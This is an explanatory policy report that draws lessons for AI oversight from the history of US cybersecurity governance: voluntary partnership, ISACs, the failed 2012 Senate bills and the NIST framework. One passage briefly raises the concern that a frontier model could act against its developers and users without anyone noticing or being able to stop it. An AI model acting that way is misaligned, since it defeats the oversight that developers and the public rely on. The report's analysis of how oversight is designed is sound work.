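# What Two Decades of US Cybersecurity Governance Teach About Designing AI Oversight

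## What cyber governance and AI oversight are each meant to do

Cybersecurity governance is the set of laws, agencies and agreements with which a government tries to protect computer systems from theft, spying and sabotage. In the United States, private firms own most of the computer systems behind essential services, so since 1998 the federal government has mostly sought to influence the precautions those firms choose and pay for. It has tried voluntary partnership, legislation, rules for single industries and, from 2018, a central agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Federal oversight of the most advanced AI began only in 2023, and its main office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests new models. AI oversight faces a similar difficulty, because private companies build the systems and most of the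 people a failure would hurt are outside those companies.

### Why government intervenes in private security

The economic case rests mainly on externalities, which are costs that one party's decision imposes on others. Suppose a firm can buy a $1 million safeguard that would prevent a 10% chance of a breach costing the firm $5 million and everyone else $50 million. Counting only its own losses, the firm correctly calculates an expected saving of $500,000 (10% of $5 million) and declines. Society's expected saving is $5.5 million (10% of $55 million), so the decision forgoes a net expected benefit of $4.5 million.

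A government could get the firm to buy the safeguard by ordering the purchase, paying a little over half the price, or making the firm pay for some of the harm to others. The safeguard pays for itself once the firm's own share of the loss passes $10 million, so a court would need to make the firm pay for only a tenth of the harm to others.

*Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) cites Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company that had to halt operations in 2021 after an attack with ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The shutdown led to emergency declarations in 17 states and affected people who had never bought anything from Colonial. Sometimes no single firm is at fault. In October 2016 teenage hackers took over hundreds of thousands of webcams and similar devices, many still on their factory passwords, and used them to disrupt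 large parts of the internet in North America, largely harming people who had nothing to do with the devices. *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (Moore, 2010) described the same pattern at power companies, which were moving their control systems onto ordinary internet technology because it was cheaper to run. A long blackout costs society far more than the utility loses in revenue, so Moore expected utilities to spend too little on preventing one.

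Buyers' ignorance is the other standard reason to intervene. Moore explains it with the economist George Akerlof's used-car market. A town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $1,500, the average. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only the bad cars remain and the price falls towards $1,000. The software market works in much the same way. Even a company's chief security officer can't easily tell whether a product is secure, so customers choose on price and features, and vendors who spend heavily on security can't charge for it. Moore argues that poor information probably leads society to spend on the wrong things, but doesn't prove that it spends too little on security overall.

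Both problems would matter less if the government ran the systems itself. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm national security, the economy or public health, such as power, water and hospitals, and private owners hold much of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The exact share is uncertain. *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent* (Rosenzweig, 2022) reports that three students at George Washington University refuted the 85% figure, which American leaders had cited for years as an implicit argument for leaving decisions to the owners. The computer systems that support the infrastructure do seem to be mostly private, as *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) describes them. That report is from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

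### How good the evidence of market failure is

For about 25 years, presidents left most of private cybersecurity to the market. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) departed from this approach. It said that voluntary measures had brought real improvements but that the overall results were "inadequate and inconsistent", and that the market often disadvantaged owners who invested in security. On this view, regulation would stop firms from competing to spend less on security than their rivals.

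Healey and colleagues object that officials asserted the failure without measuring it. They point out that the government generally does legal and economic analysis before it blocks a merger. For cybersecurity, the literature consists mostly of anecdotes, and Harry Coker, then the national cyber director, complained publicly about how little anyone knew about the gap between the risks a business has reason to reduce and the risks society would want it to reduce. Healey and colleagues don't oppose regulation, and they think water systems, for instance, may need updated rules. They ask regulators to name the particular failure each rule addresses and show that it exists, and they ask anyone repealing a rule to do the same work first.

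Whether the invented firm's decision is a market failure depends on the numbers. If the chance of a breach were 1% instead of 10%, the safeguard would save society an expected $550,000, which is less than it costs. The firm would then be right to refuse it, even though a breach would still do $50 million of harm to other people. If the chance stayed at 10% but the firm's own loss were $12 million, the firm would buy the safeguard without being required to. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that an externality is not enough to establish a market failure. It also concludes that the alleged failures are much smaller than they look, but supporting that conclusion requires the same missing measurements.

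Policy has since changed direction, but the measurements are still missing. The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) makes no argument about market failure and promises to remove "burdensome, ineffective regulations". *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the strategy does not identify which regulations are burdensome and that the previous administration had barely begun to act on its own case for regulating.

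### Mandates, authority and the tools of regulation

A mandate is the job that a law or a president gives to a public body, and authority is what that body may legally require others to do. A body can easily have a mandate without enough authority to carry it out. In 2023 the White House gave CISA a broad mandate by describing it as the "national coordinator" for critical infrastructure security, but conceded in the same document that the government would need new legal powers before it could set security rules in some sectors. It also planned to ask Congress to give the Cyber Safety Review Board, which already had the job of investigating major incidents, the authority to investigate them fully.

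The weakest tool is guidance, which firms may ignore. The best-known example is the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology first published in 2014. A standard defines a level of protection precisely enough to check, but it binds a firm only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. *How to Bake Cybersecurity Regulations* (Daniel, 2023) argues that industry's failure to agree on voluntary standards held security back for 15 years. Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, recommends that regulators specify the result and let firms choose the method, because methods go out of date. Codes sent by text message, for example, were a reasonable second check on a login until criminals learned to get around them.

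A reporting duty makes a firm disclose information but doesn't directly make the firm safer. CIRCIA, a 2022 law, directs CISA to require critical infrastructure firms to report serious cyber incidents. The Colonial case shows why the government needs these reports, since officials waited five days for technical information about the breach. Licensing is the strongest control before the fact, because a firm, such as the operator of a nuclear plant, needs permission before it acts and the regulator can refuse. Liability applies afterwards and makes a firm pay for harm it has caused. Daniel notes that software producers bear little or no liability.

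Moore compared these approaches using work by legal scholars, who found that safety rules and liability work best together. Rules set in advance work poorly when the regulator knows little about the possible harm or cannot tell what the minimum standard should be. Liability works poorly when injured parties often fail to win damages, or when the firm could not pay the damages in full. Moore judged that all of these conditions often held in cybersecurity, and therefore favored compulsory disclosure as a lighter alternative. Moore acknowledged, however, that better information does not by itself cure an externality. In the invented example, publishing news of the breach might lose the firm some customers and so raise its $5 million loss, but other people would still bear the $50 million loss.

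### What overseers of frontier AI want to prevent

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Overseers fear that people will use such a model to make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and that a foreign state or criminal group will steal the model itself. They also fear that a model will act against the intentions of its developers and users without anyone noticing or being able to stop it. The White House said in 2023 that AI systems "can act in ways unexpected to even their own creators". AI oversight therefore differs from most cyber regulation, where the firm is usually the victim of an attack and the regulator wants it to keep intruders out. A frontier developer must also keep intruders out, but much of the concern is about what its product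 can do when it works. The arithmetic of the safeguard still applies, as does Moore's caution about liability, since a developer cannot pay out more than it owns.

### Why "underperformed" is hard to measure

The number of successful attacks has gone up, but it is a poor measure of two decades of cyber policy because it also depends on how many attacks are attempted. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in one year and 10% succeed, and some years later they make 4,000 and 5% succeed. Incidents have doubled from 100 to 200, even though defenders have halved the attackers' success rate.

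Cyber defenses may have improved even as incidents and losses grew. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, gathered figures from security companies and found defenses improving on several measures. The time firms take to detect and eject an intruder fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. The share of tested applications free of the most critical kinds of web flaw rose from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025. Yet companies were reporting 6.5 times as many incidents each quarter as in 2008, and the median loss per incident was about 15 times higher. Healey and Jain admit that much of the data has problems, and look for trends on which separate sources agree. Some figures are ambiguous even when accurate. Google counted 97 "zero-day" flaws in 2023, over 50% more than the year before. These are flaws that attackers exploited before the software's maker had a fix. The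 increase could mean that software got weaker, or that defenders patched old flaws so fast that attackers had to find new ones. Disclosure laws also make incident counts harder to interpret, because they reveal incidents that firms would once have hidden.

Auditors at GAO and federal cyber officials have disagreed over whether the results of cyber policy can be measured well. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) criticized the 2023 strategy and its implementation plan for having no measures of results. Staff at the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, replied that they would track the share of the plan's 69 initiatives finished on time, and that good measures of outcomes did not exist in the field. GAO suggested counting the warnings that agencies produced from incident reports, or tracking the value of ransomware incidents, which the Treasury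 put at about $886 million for 2021. The office answered that these were measures of output. That was a fair objection to counting warnings, which mainly measures an agency's activity. The value of ransomware incidents comes closer to measuring results, but it can rise because there are more criminals, whatever the government does. In August 2025 GAO's recommendation was still open, and the office expected to meet it in a 2026 update of the plan.

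Better evidence requires a comparison group. American states adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, and Moore cites researchers who used those differences to estimate the laws' effect on identity theft. They found a small but statistically significant reduction. A federal agency that starts work everywhere at once provides no comparison group, so judging it has to rely more on what it had the power to do and whether firms changed their behavior in response.

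### Six questions to ask of any overseer

1. Whom does it cover? Healey and Jain report that since 2008 the largest companies have become about a third less likely to suffer an incident and small businesses twice as likely. An overseer that deals only with large firms could miss most of the deterioration.
2. What can it compel? The answer should name a tool and a penalty. "Coordinate" and "encourage" describe a mandate.
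3. What can it see? Some bodies depend on what firms choose to tell them. Financial regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks, and even there, Healey and colleagues note, failures still happen.
4. What skills and money does it have? Daniel doubts that many regulators hold all the necessary expertise in-house, and GAO found that the plan for the 2023 strategy did not give the cost of its initiatives.
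5. Who checks it? Courts, legislators, auditors and outside experts can all catch an overseer that exceeds its powers or neglects its job. Somebody also has to look at the whole: GAO counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations in 2026, of which 80 had the same kind of reporting requirement as another.
6. Does it survive a change of government? The White House created the post of cybersecurity coordinator in December 2009 and, under another president, abolished it in May 2018. In January 2021 Congress put a national cyber director into law. That office was still working after the presidency changed hands in 2025, though the policy it had been coordinating did not last.

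## 1998–2009: Voluntary partnership with infrastructure owners

The voluntary model began with a presidential order in July 1996, when President Clinton set up a commission on threats to eight kinds of infrastructure, including power, banking and water. The Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* calls the commission the first national effort to deal with the vulnerabilities of the information age. In May 1998 Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63*, or PDD-63, which gave the country five years to develop the ability to protect its critical infrastructure from deliberate attack. After that, any disruption was to be "brief, infrequent, manageable, geographically isolated" and do very little harm.

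Clinton told officials to avoid, as far as feasible, outcomes that increased regulation or imposed unfunded mandates on companies. Agencies could regulate only after "a material failure of the market" to protect the public, and even then they had to consider alternatives first, such as economic incentives and better information. Clinton did not define a material failure or name anyone to declare one. The stated reasons for this restraint were that many of the likely targets were private, the technology and the threats were changing fast, and the government needed information that only the owners had.

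Each sector got a lead department, where a senior official worked with a "sector coordinator" from industry on a plan to find and fix the sector's weaknesses. A national coordinator in the White House oversaw the effort but could not give orders to the departments. The FBI expanded an existing unit into the National Infrastructure Protection Center, which would collect reports of attacks and issue warnings.

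The government also promised to set an example by protecting its own systems within two years, but it missed that deadline. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2003) covered three departments and the Environmental Protection Agency. More than four years after the directive, none of the four had finished listing its critical assets. Working out what a single asset depended on could take six or seven months.

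### The first ISACs

Clinton had proposed a single information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), modeled partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with no regulatory or police role. He left the design to industry, which built separate ISACs for individual sectors. Financial firms opened the first in October 1999, telecommunications and electricity companies followed in 2000, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004) lists 15. Healthcare, agriculture and the defense industry still had none.

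The ISACs differed in funding, staffing and services. The financial ISAC hired a contractor to run a watch desk around the clock and held a conference call on threats every two weeks. Its members paid from nothing to $50,000 a year, depending on the service they wanted. The government supplied the telecommunications ISAC's building, manager and watch staff. Volunteers from trade associations ran the food ISAC, which did no analysis because its members worried about privacy.

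The ISACs covered large organizations better than small ones. The financial ISAC had about 200 members, which held 90% of the sector's assets. Its most urgent alerts reached about a third of the country's 25,000 or more financial firms. The public transit ISAC covered fewer than 5% of transit agencies, though these carried 60 to 70% of passengers. GAO took these figures from the ISACs without checking them.

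### How a warning was to travel, and where it stopped

Suppose a power company finds an intruder in the computers that control its substations. Under PDD-63, the warning would travel like this:

1. The company reports the intrusion to the electricity ISAC.
2. The ISAC removes details that could expose the company, compares the report with others and alerts its members.
3. The ISAC passes the cleaned-up report to the FBI's center.
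4. The center combines it with police and intelligence information and looks for a pattern.
5. The center clears any secret material with the intelligence agencies, removes what it cannot reveal, and sends a warning with advice to all the ISACs. A water utility in another state can then block the same intruder.

The first problem was that the power company had little reason to start the process. It had already suffered the intrusion, and a report would mostly benefit the water utility. A council of ISACs told GAO that this was perhaps the greatest barrier to sharing, because firms could easily foresee the costs and risks but often struggled to see the benefits.

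Lawyers gave companies further reasons not to share information. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request government records, so a report to the FBI might reach a journalist, a competitor or another attacker. Companies also feared that exchanging information with rivals could break antitrust law. Of the five ISACs that GAO examined in 2003, three shared past incident data with industry partners who needed it, but only one shared the data with the government. The financial ISAC gave government and police no access to its database. Nextgov's *NIPC cyberdefense vision blurred* (2001) reported that the FBI's center had achieved two-way sharing with only one ISAC.

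With so few reports coming in, the center had little to analyze. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2001) found that the center had not developed the strategic analysis that Clinton had ordered. According to InternetNews' *NIPC Gets Failing Grade in Warning of Hacker Attacks*, it had issued 81 warnings and related products since 1998, but most of the warnings concerned attacks already under way.

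Secrecy slowed the flow of information from the government back to infrastructure owners. Clinton had foreseen this and ordered a study of how classification would affect the sharing of useful information. Six years later, the ISACs still complained to GAO that the government sent them too little information, often late or too vague to act on. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2005) describes a case in which water sector representatives called the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) about a possible terrorist threat. Staff said they could not share any information and told them to "watch the news".

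### A new department and a market strategy

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in the Homeland Security Act of November 2002 and moved most of the FBI center's work there. The department's job was to analyze threats, issue warnings, write a national plan and recommend protective measures. To address the fear of disclosure, the act also restricted how governments could use or release infrastructure information that firms gave DHS voluntarily. DHS opened a program to receive this information in February 2004. But in 2005, financial firms told the Government Accountability Office that the protection was unclear and had not overcome their distrust. Congress returned to the problem in the 2015 information-sharing law.

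In *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*, published in February 2003, the Bush administration said that federal regulation would "not become a primary means of securing cyberspace" and that the market would provide "the major impetus". The administration argued that a rule telling every company how to configure its systems would set a low common standard and soon go out of date. Such a rule might even reduce security by making systems more alike, presumably because one flaw would then expose many companies. The administration accepted that a "tragedy of the commons", in which choices that suit each owner leave everyone worse off, could justify government involvement, but only where the benefits exceeded the costs.

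Critics thought the strategy gave companies too little incentive to improve security. Jonathan Krim (2003) of the *Washington Post* reported that the administration had backed away from several experts' proposals for government requirements and funding. It had also cut much of the draft's language about using market forces to make software vendors improve product safety, according to eWeek's *Cyber-Security Plan Counts on Private Sectors Input*. In *American Cyberspace*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that the government should buy secure products and make companies liable for insecure ones. Both measures would have changed firms' financial incentives, which the strategy mostly left alone. Security experts and Washington insiders quoted in *Cyber Plans Future Bleak* (Fisher 2003) said many of the initiatives would probably never happen.

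In December 2003 President Bush replaced PDD-63 with the directive HSPD-7, which kept the voluntary model and reassigned the sectors. The departments in the right-hand column are the forerunners of today's sector risk management agencies.

| Sector | Lead in 1998 | Lead from December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Banking and finance | Treasury | Treasury |
| Electricity, oil and gas | Energy | Energy |
| Water | Environmental Protection Agency | Environmental Protection Agency |
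| Public health | Health and Human Services | Health and Human Services |
| Information technology and telecommunications | Commerce | Homeland Security |
| Transportation, including pipelines | Transportation | Homeland Security |
| Chemicals | None | Homeland Security |
| Agriculture and food | None | Agriculture; Health and Human Services |

HSPD-7 required the lead departments to work with their sectors, assess weaknesses or help assess them, encourage good practice and report to DHS every year. It also made DHS the focal point for cybersecurity across all the sectors. Power companies and chemical plants came under some mandatory rules later in the decade, but participation remained voluntary in most sectors.

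### What the auditors found

In 2005 GAO listed 13 cyber duties that law and policy had given DHS and found that the department had not fully carried out any of them. DHS had no national assessment of cyber threats and no plan for restoring key internet functions after a major failure. Counting only completed duties is harsher than it needs to be, since it treats a half-finished duty like one that nobody has started. DHS did run a watch center and an alert service with more than 270,000 subscribers. But officials inside and outside government told GAO that most of the center's alerts were not useful because they lacked detail or repeated what people already knew.

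Leadership was a serious weakness at DHS. At least five senior cyber officials left in about a year, including the head of the National Cyber Security Division, which the department had set up in 2003 to lead this work. Two ISACs said the turnover had hindered their work with the division. An agency that cannot give orders depends heavily on industry knowing and trusting its staff, so departures probably hurt it more than they would hurt a regulator. The division also ranked too low to make commitments to industry on the department's behalf. DHS once canceled an important cyber event without explanation, and it took almost a year to respond formally to some of industry's recommendations. Some key contractors had to work without pay while waiting for DHS to renew their contracts. DHS accepted that much remained to be done but denied that such problems had kept it from achieving significant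 results.

The sector plans that Clinton had asked for in 1998 came out in their new form in May 2007. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2007) compared 17 of the plans against 30 cyber criteria drawn from DHS's own guidance. No plan fully met all 30. The information technology plan met about 28 and the telecommunications plan 27, but agriculture and food met only 10 and commercial facilities 8. Banking met 19, even though it had the oldest ISAC and regulators who inspected its largest firms, so the scores are a poor guide to how secure each sector was, though they do show whether officials had thought the job through. Fewer than half of the plans fully described any incentive for firms to assess their own risks, a large omission because firms were free to do nothing. DHS officials replied that these were early efforts, that some sectors had never worked together before, and that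 the plans would improve.

Two years later the plans had hardly improved. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2009) reports that the responsible departments had updated nine of the 17. Only three of those updates filled any of the cyber gaps, and each addressed no more than three missing criteria. Officials at several departments didn't know that GAO had found gaps, and DHS had not specifically asked for cybersecurity changes in its instructions for the updates. Only five sectors reported progress against their commitments as DHS guidance required, which DHS attributed partly to its own failure to follow up.

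### How well the case for partnership held up

Supporters of partnership could fairly say that owners know their own systems best. A federal official is unlikely to know which controller a water utility can safely switch off during an attack. The audits give this argument some support. DHS officials told GAO that sectors with a longer history of cooperation generally wrote better plans, and most of the ISACs in the 2003 audit spoke well of the FBI's center and were satisfied with their lead agencies. But a utility that understands its own equipment may still know little about the damage elsewhere if that equipment failed, and most sectors had no process for working out the consequences of a cyberattack on their assets.

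The argument that threats change faster than rules has held up less well, because the voluntary plans changed slowly too. The 2003 strategy's objection also applied mainly to rules about how to configure systems, and would be much weaker against the results-based rules that Daniel later recommended.

Trust is harder to judge. GAO accepted that firms might find it hard to confide in a lead department that also regulated them, and this was a good reason to keep the ISACs separate. But banks were also wary of DHS, which did not regulate them. Keeping regulators out did not solve the problems that sector representatives described to GAO in 2005: they couldn't tell who would see their information, got little that was useful in return, and kept losing their contacts to turnover.

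The Internet Governance Project (2026), which favors decentralized security, offers a different defense. It argues that operators already have strong commercial reasons to protect their networks, and that the legal obstacles to sharing are "a myth", since antitrust authorities have accepted legitimate sharing for more than two decades. The real obstacle, it says, is that government clearinghouses provide too little of value. The 2005 audit fits that diagnosis quite well, because firms remained reluctant to share after Congress had given them legal protection. But the argument supports cooperation among private firms more than the partnership the government had built, and it leaves out externalities.

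DHS made a better point in its reply to the 2009 audit: an out-of-date plan does not prove that a sector has stopped planning for cyberattacks. None of these audits tested companies' defenses or compared voluntary sectors with regulated ones, so they cannot show that regulation would have produced better security. GAO itself concluded that the country did not know precisely how much progress it had made in protecting these systems. That lack of knowledge also made Clinton's test for regulation very hard to apply, because showing that the market had failed would have required information that owners did not have to provide.

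GAO recommended that DHS decide whether sector planning should remain the national approach. DHS agreed to keep assessing it, but said it could try other options alongside the existing plans. GAO wanted the White House's new cybersecurity coordinator to help decide, but in September 2009 the president had not yet appointed one.

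## 2009–2015: Congress rejects security standards and passes information sharing

President Obama filled the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator in December 2009, and by June 2010 two Senate committees had approved general cybersecurity bills. Joe Lieberman, an independent who chaired the Homeland Security Committee, sponsored one of them with Susan Collins, the committee's senior Republican, and Tom Carper, a Democrat. Their bill would have let the government set binding security requirements in any sector, a power it then had in only a few.

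### The 2010 bill and the "kill switch" charge

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010) presents Lieberman and Collins's case for a new center inside DHS. The center would set performance requirements for particular systems whose failure could cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or severe economic damage, and owners would choose how to meet them. Owners would also have to report cyberattacks, but the center would have no power to make them do so.

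The public argument was mostly about another part of the bill, which let the president declare a "national cyber emergency" and order protective measures at these systems. The privacy group EPIC's *New Cybersecurity Legislation Introduced* (2010) noted that such measures could not override federal wiretapping and surveillance law. But the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, feared that the powers "include authority to shut down or limit Internet traffic on private systems", according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010).

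Opponents called this an internet kill switch. The name fitted an earlier bill better, in which Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe had proposed letting the government "order the disconnection" of some networks. That power was so unpopular that senators removed it, as the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2011) recounts. (The phrase has since become respectable enough for the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act to use it as a title.)

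Lieberman and Collins replied that the president already had a much broader power. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close or take over communications networks during a war or the threat of one, without telling Congress first. DHS had testified that month that the president would rely on this power, among others, in a cyberattack. The bill's new power would last 30 days at a time, and Congress would have to approve any extension beyond 120 days. These limits addressed the concern about duration well, but the old power was still a problem. The sponsors said their bill would make a president less likely to use it, but did not say the bill would repeal it. Free Press (2011), a media advocacy group, still objected the next February that the bill defined an emergency vaguely and lacked effective checks.

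The committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote, but it never became law. Few of the objections concerned the bill's security requirements, which would have applied every day, not just in an emergency.

### A mandatory bill becomes a voluntary one

Lieberman tried again in February 2012 with the Cybersecurity Act of 2012. As the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity: Selected Legal Issues* (2012) explains, the bill would have had DHS identify the main cyber risks, designate the systems whose disruption could cause mass deaths, catastrophic economic damage or severe harm to national security, and set performance standards for those systems. Owners could challenge a designation in court. Owners of designated systems would have to certify each year that they met the standards or hire an outside assessor to check, and DHS could inspect if it reasonably suspected a violation.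 DHS would not add requirements for sectors whose existing rules were adequate.

This regulation would have been fairly narrow. DHS could not have designated commercial information technology products, so the companies that sold flawed software to a power plant would have had no new duties. In return for complying, the plant's owner would have been exempt from punitive damages after an attack.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed the bill and sent Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, to testify that new mandates would "drive up costs and misallocate business resources without necessarily increasing security". By July the sponsors could see they would not get the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate, so they rewrote the bill. *The Revised Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), a summary of the new version, shows how much they gave up.

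| | February 2012 version | July 2012 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | DHS | Industry groups, with review by a council of agencies |
| Must designated owners meet them? | Yes | No |
| Penalty for falling short | Civil fines | None |
| Reward for meeting them | Immunity from punitive damages | The same immunity, faster security clearances, priority technical help |
| Must designated owners report incidents? | Yes | Yes, if significant |

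Lieberman disliked the change. In the committee's *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks* (2012), he said the sponsors had feared "a race to the bottom" if firms could opt out, because some would save money by neglecting security and others would not realize how vulnerable they were. The July version addressed these same problems of externalities and poor information only with rewards.

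### Two failed votes

On July 26 the Senate voted 84 to 11 to take up the bill, as Voteview's *112th Congress > Senate > Vote 420* (2012) records. On August 2 a motion to end debate failed 52 to 46, according to the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012).

Cyberattacks then seemed to strengthen the sponsors' case. On August 15 a virus erased 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and over the next two months attackers repeatedly knocked the websites of at least nine large American banks offline. But when the Senate voted again on November 14, the motion got one vote fewer and failed 51 to 47.

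Both votes split nearly along party lines. Five Republicans voted with the sponsors in August and four in November, while a handful of Democrats voted against them each time. Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, supported the bill but voted no in August because Senate rules allow only a senator on the winning side to ask for a second vote. Even with every Democrat, the sponsors would have fallen short, with 58 votes in August and 57 in November. They needed more Republicans, and the November debate in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012) shows why they couldn't get them.

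Business opposition continued after the bill was rewritten. In a letter to senators on the day of the second vote, the Chamber objected that the new council would have "overwhelming authority" over how companies protected their computers. It also argued that companies would move staff and money from fighting attackers to satisfying the government, and said it might count the vote in its annual scorecard on members of Congress. In August, Reid had told the Senate that the bill was failing "principally because of the Chamber of Commerce" (Congressional Record, 2012).

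The Chamber's complaint looks exaggerated, since nobody had to join the scheme, but it had some basis. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill gave agencies no new authority to set standards, but regulators that already had such authority could still turn the voluntary practices into rules. Compliance Week (2012) reported that the two sides disagreed about whether the scheme would really be voluntary.

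Many Republicans also doubted that DHS could do the job. Senator Chuck Grassley pointed to its program for regulating security at chemical plants. After five years and nearly $500 million, the department had only just begun to approve security plans for the program's more than 4,000 sites. Barbara Mikulski, a Democrat who voted for the bill, admitted that she was still skeptical too. The audits of the previous decade gave both senators good reason for doubt. DHS had struggled in an advisory role, and the bill would have made it a regulator.

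Privacy was harder to settle, because concessions to one side lost support on the other. Under the bill's information-sharing title, companies would send threat data to a civilian office, probably in DHS, which would instantly pass it to the military and intelligence agencies. Senator Dianne Feinstein said that several senators would not accept a military office in that role. The director of the American Civil Liberties Union said the title "strikes the right balance". But Grassley argued that its limits on using the data in criminal cases would rebuild the pre-9/11 wall between intelligence and police work, and Republicans wanted to let companies deal directly with defense agencies. The changes did not satisfy every privacy advocate either. Ron Wyden, a Democrat whom Lieberman had named as pressing for stronger protections, voted no both times.

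The senior Republicans on eight committees and subcommittees with a claim to jurisdiction over cybersecurity sponsored a rival bill, the SECURE IT Act. Several of them complained that Lieberman's bill had bypassed their committees and that Reid would not allow amendments. Reid's allies said he would allow a limited number. John McCain asked for about five and Lieberman said five would be fine, but the motion failed minutes later.

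The rival bill probably hurt Lieberman's bill more than the procedural dispute did. It offered companies legal protection for sharing threat information and set no security standards, so business groups could support the part of Lieberman's bill they wanted without accepting the rest. Weakening his standards further would not have matched that offer.

### A framework with no minimum

President Obama responded in February 2013 with Executive Order 13636. Lieberman had already explained that a president could use such an order to set standards for all the critical sectors, but could enforce them only where regulators already had the power, and could not protect companies from lawsuits or change the laws on sharing information.

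The order gave the work to NIST, the federal standards institute, which cannot enforce its own rules. It published the Cybersecurity Framework a year later. Choi (2024), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, describes it as, in practice, a manual for self-assessment. It has three main parts:

- **Functions** are the five jobs of a security program: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. A 2023 draft added a sixth, governing the other five. Each function breaks down into many smaller outcomes.
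- **Profiles** are lists of those outcomes. A firm writes a current profile of what it already achieves and a target profile of what it wants to achieve, and it decides what to put in the target.
- **Tiers** describe how formal and consistent the firm's risk management is, from "partial" (tier 1) to "adaptive" (tier 4). NIST encourages firms to move up only where the benefits justify the cost.

Under "respond", the framework lists as an outcome that firms fix newly found flaws or document them as accepted risks. For details, it refers to a longer NIST catalog, which lets each organization set its own repair deadline. If two water utilities found the same flaw in the software that controls their pumps, one could set a deadline of a week and the other could set a deadline of a year, or document the flaw as an accepted risk, without either departing from the framework.

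The costs and benefits a firm weighs under the framework are also its own. The hypothetical firm that refused the $1 million safeguard could follow every step and still refuse the safeguard. The framework can help a firm that has misjudged its own risks, but it gives no firm a reason to spend money on protecting other people.

The NIST framework seems popular with firms. Choi cites research by Scott Shackelford and colleagues, who found that it was the dominant framework among small and medium-sized businesses, and a 2022 letter in which the Chamber of Commerce said that "broad swaths" of business supported it. Choi attributes this popularity largely to the framework's flexibility. That flexibility also lets almost any firm call itself an adopter without changing what it does, so adoption figures are weak evidence of better security. NIST discourages firms from claiming to be "compliant".

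There is even less evidence on the framework's results. Choi finds no clear evidence that following it improves security. Incidents at federal agencies rose by more than 1,120% between 2006 and 2014 under an older NIST method that the framework closely resembles, but incident counts are a poor measure of security. The framework may well have helped some firms, but nobody has shown how much, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a common measure of performance.

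### Whether soft rules hardened into law

Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, takes a more hopeful view. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Liu treats the framework as proof that voluntary guidance ("soft law") can gradually become binding ("hard law"), and recommends the same route for AI:

1. In 2014 Congress wrote NIST's role into law but kept the framework voluntary.
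2. In 2016 officials reorganized the yearly security audits of federal agencies around the five functions. This took no new law or order.
3. In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to use the framework. They had 90 days to report on their risks to the White House budget office, which could flag or cut the technology budgets of those that did badly.
4. The framework then spread to contractors through government purchasing, and to other firms that took it as the default.
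5. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states gave firms a defense against lawsuits over data breaches if their security programs followed a recognized framework such as NIST's.

As a contrast, Liu describes the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from 2012. The administration drafted a bill in 2015 to make them enforceable, but no one in Congress sponsored it. Liu attributes this to the White House's lack of control over the companies that collect consumers' data, whereas it controls its agencies' budgets and its contractors' terms.

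That explanation is persuasive, but it also limits the argument. The framework became mandatory for federal agencies, but Obama had ordered it for critical infrastructure, where Liu acknowledges it is still voluntary for private owners. The state laws don't require anyone to use it either, and a firm that ignores them loses only a possible defense in court.

Choi's objection is more fundamental because it concerns what a firm must do once the framework binds it. If a firm may choose its own targets and deadlines, a law requiring it to follow the framework mainly requires paperwork. Ohio's law seems particularly weak because it lets a firm cite the framework as evidence of reasonable care, even though the framework does not define reasonable care. Liu is right that the framework acquired legal force in places, but it still set no minimum level of security.

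NIST left the minimum out partly because the order told it to rely on voluntary standards as far as possible. Choi thinks NIST had also learned from experience that strict software standards fail. From the 1960s it wrote mandatory standards for federal computing. Each took three years, or five with an outside industry body. NIST made COBOL the government's standard programming language in 1972 and expected it to remain dominant, but programmers preferred newer languages such as C, and noncompliance became normal. NIST also tried to standardize how people documented and tested software, with even less success, because experts did not agree on what worked.

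Encryption was the main exception. NIST held an open competition for a new encryption method and published the winner in 2001, which came into use worldwide. An encryption method does one job, and experts can compare the candidates mathematically. Choi concludes that a central agency can set good standards where experts agree and can measure the result, but that experts don't agree on software quality in general and can't measure it.

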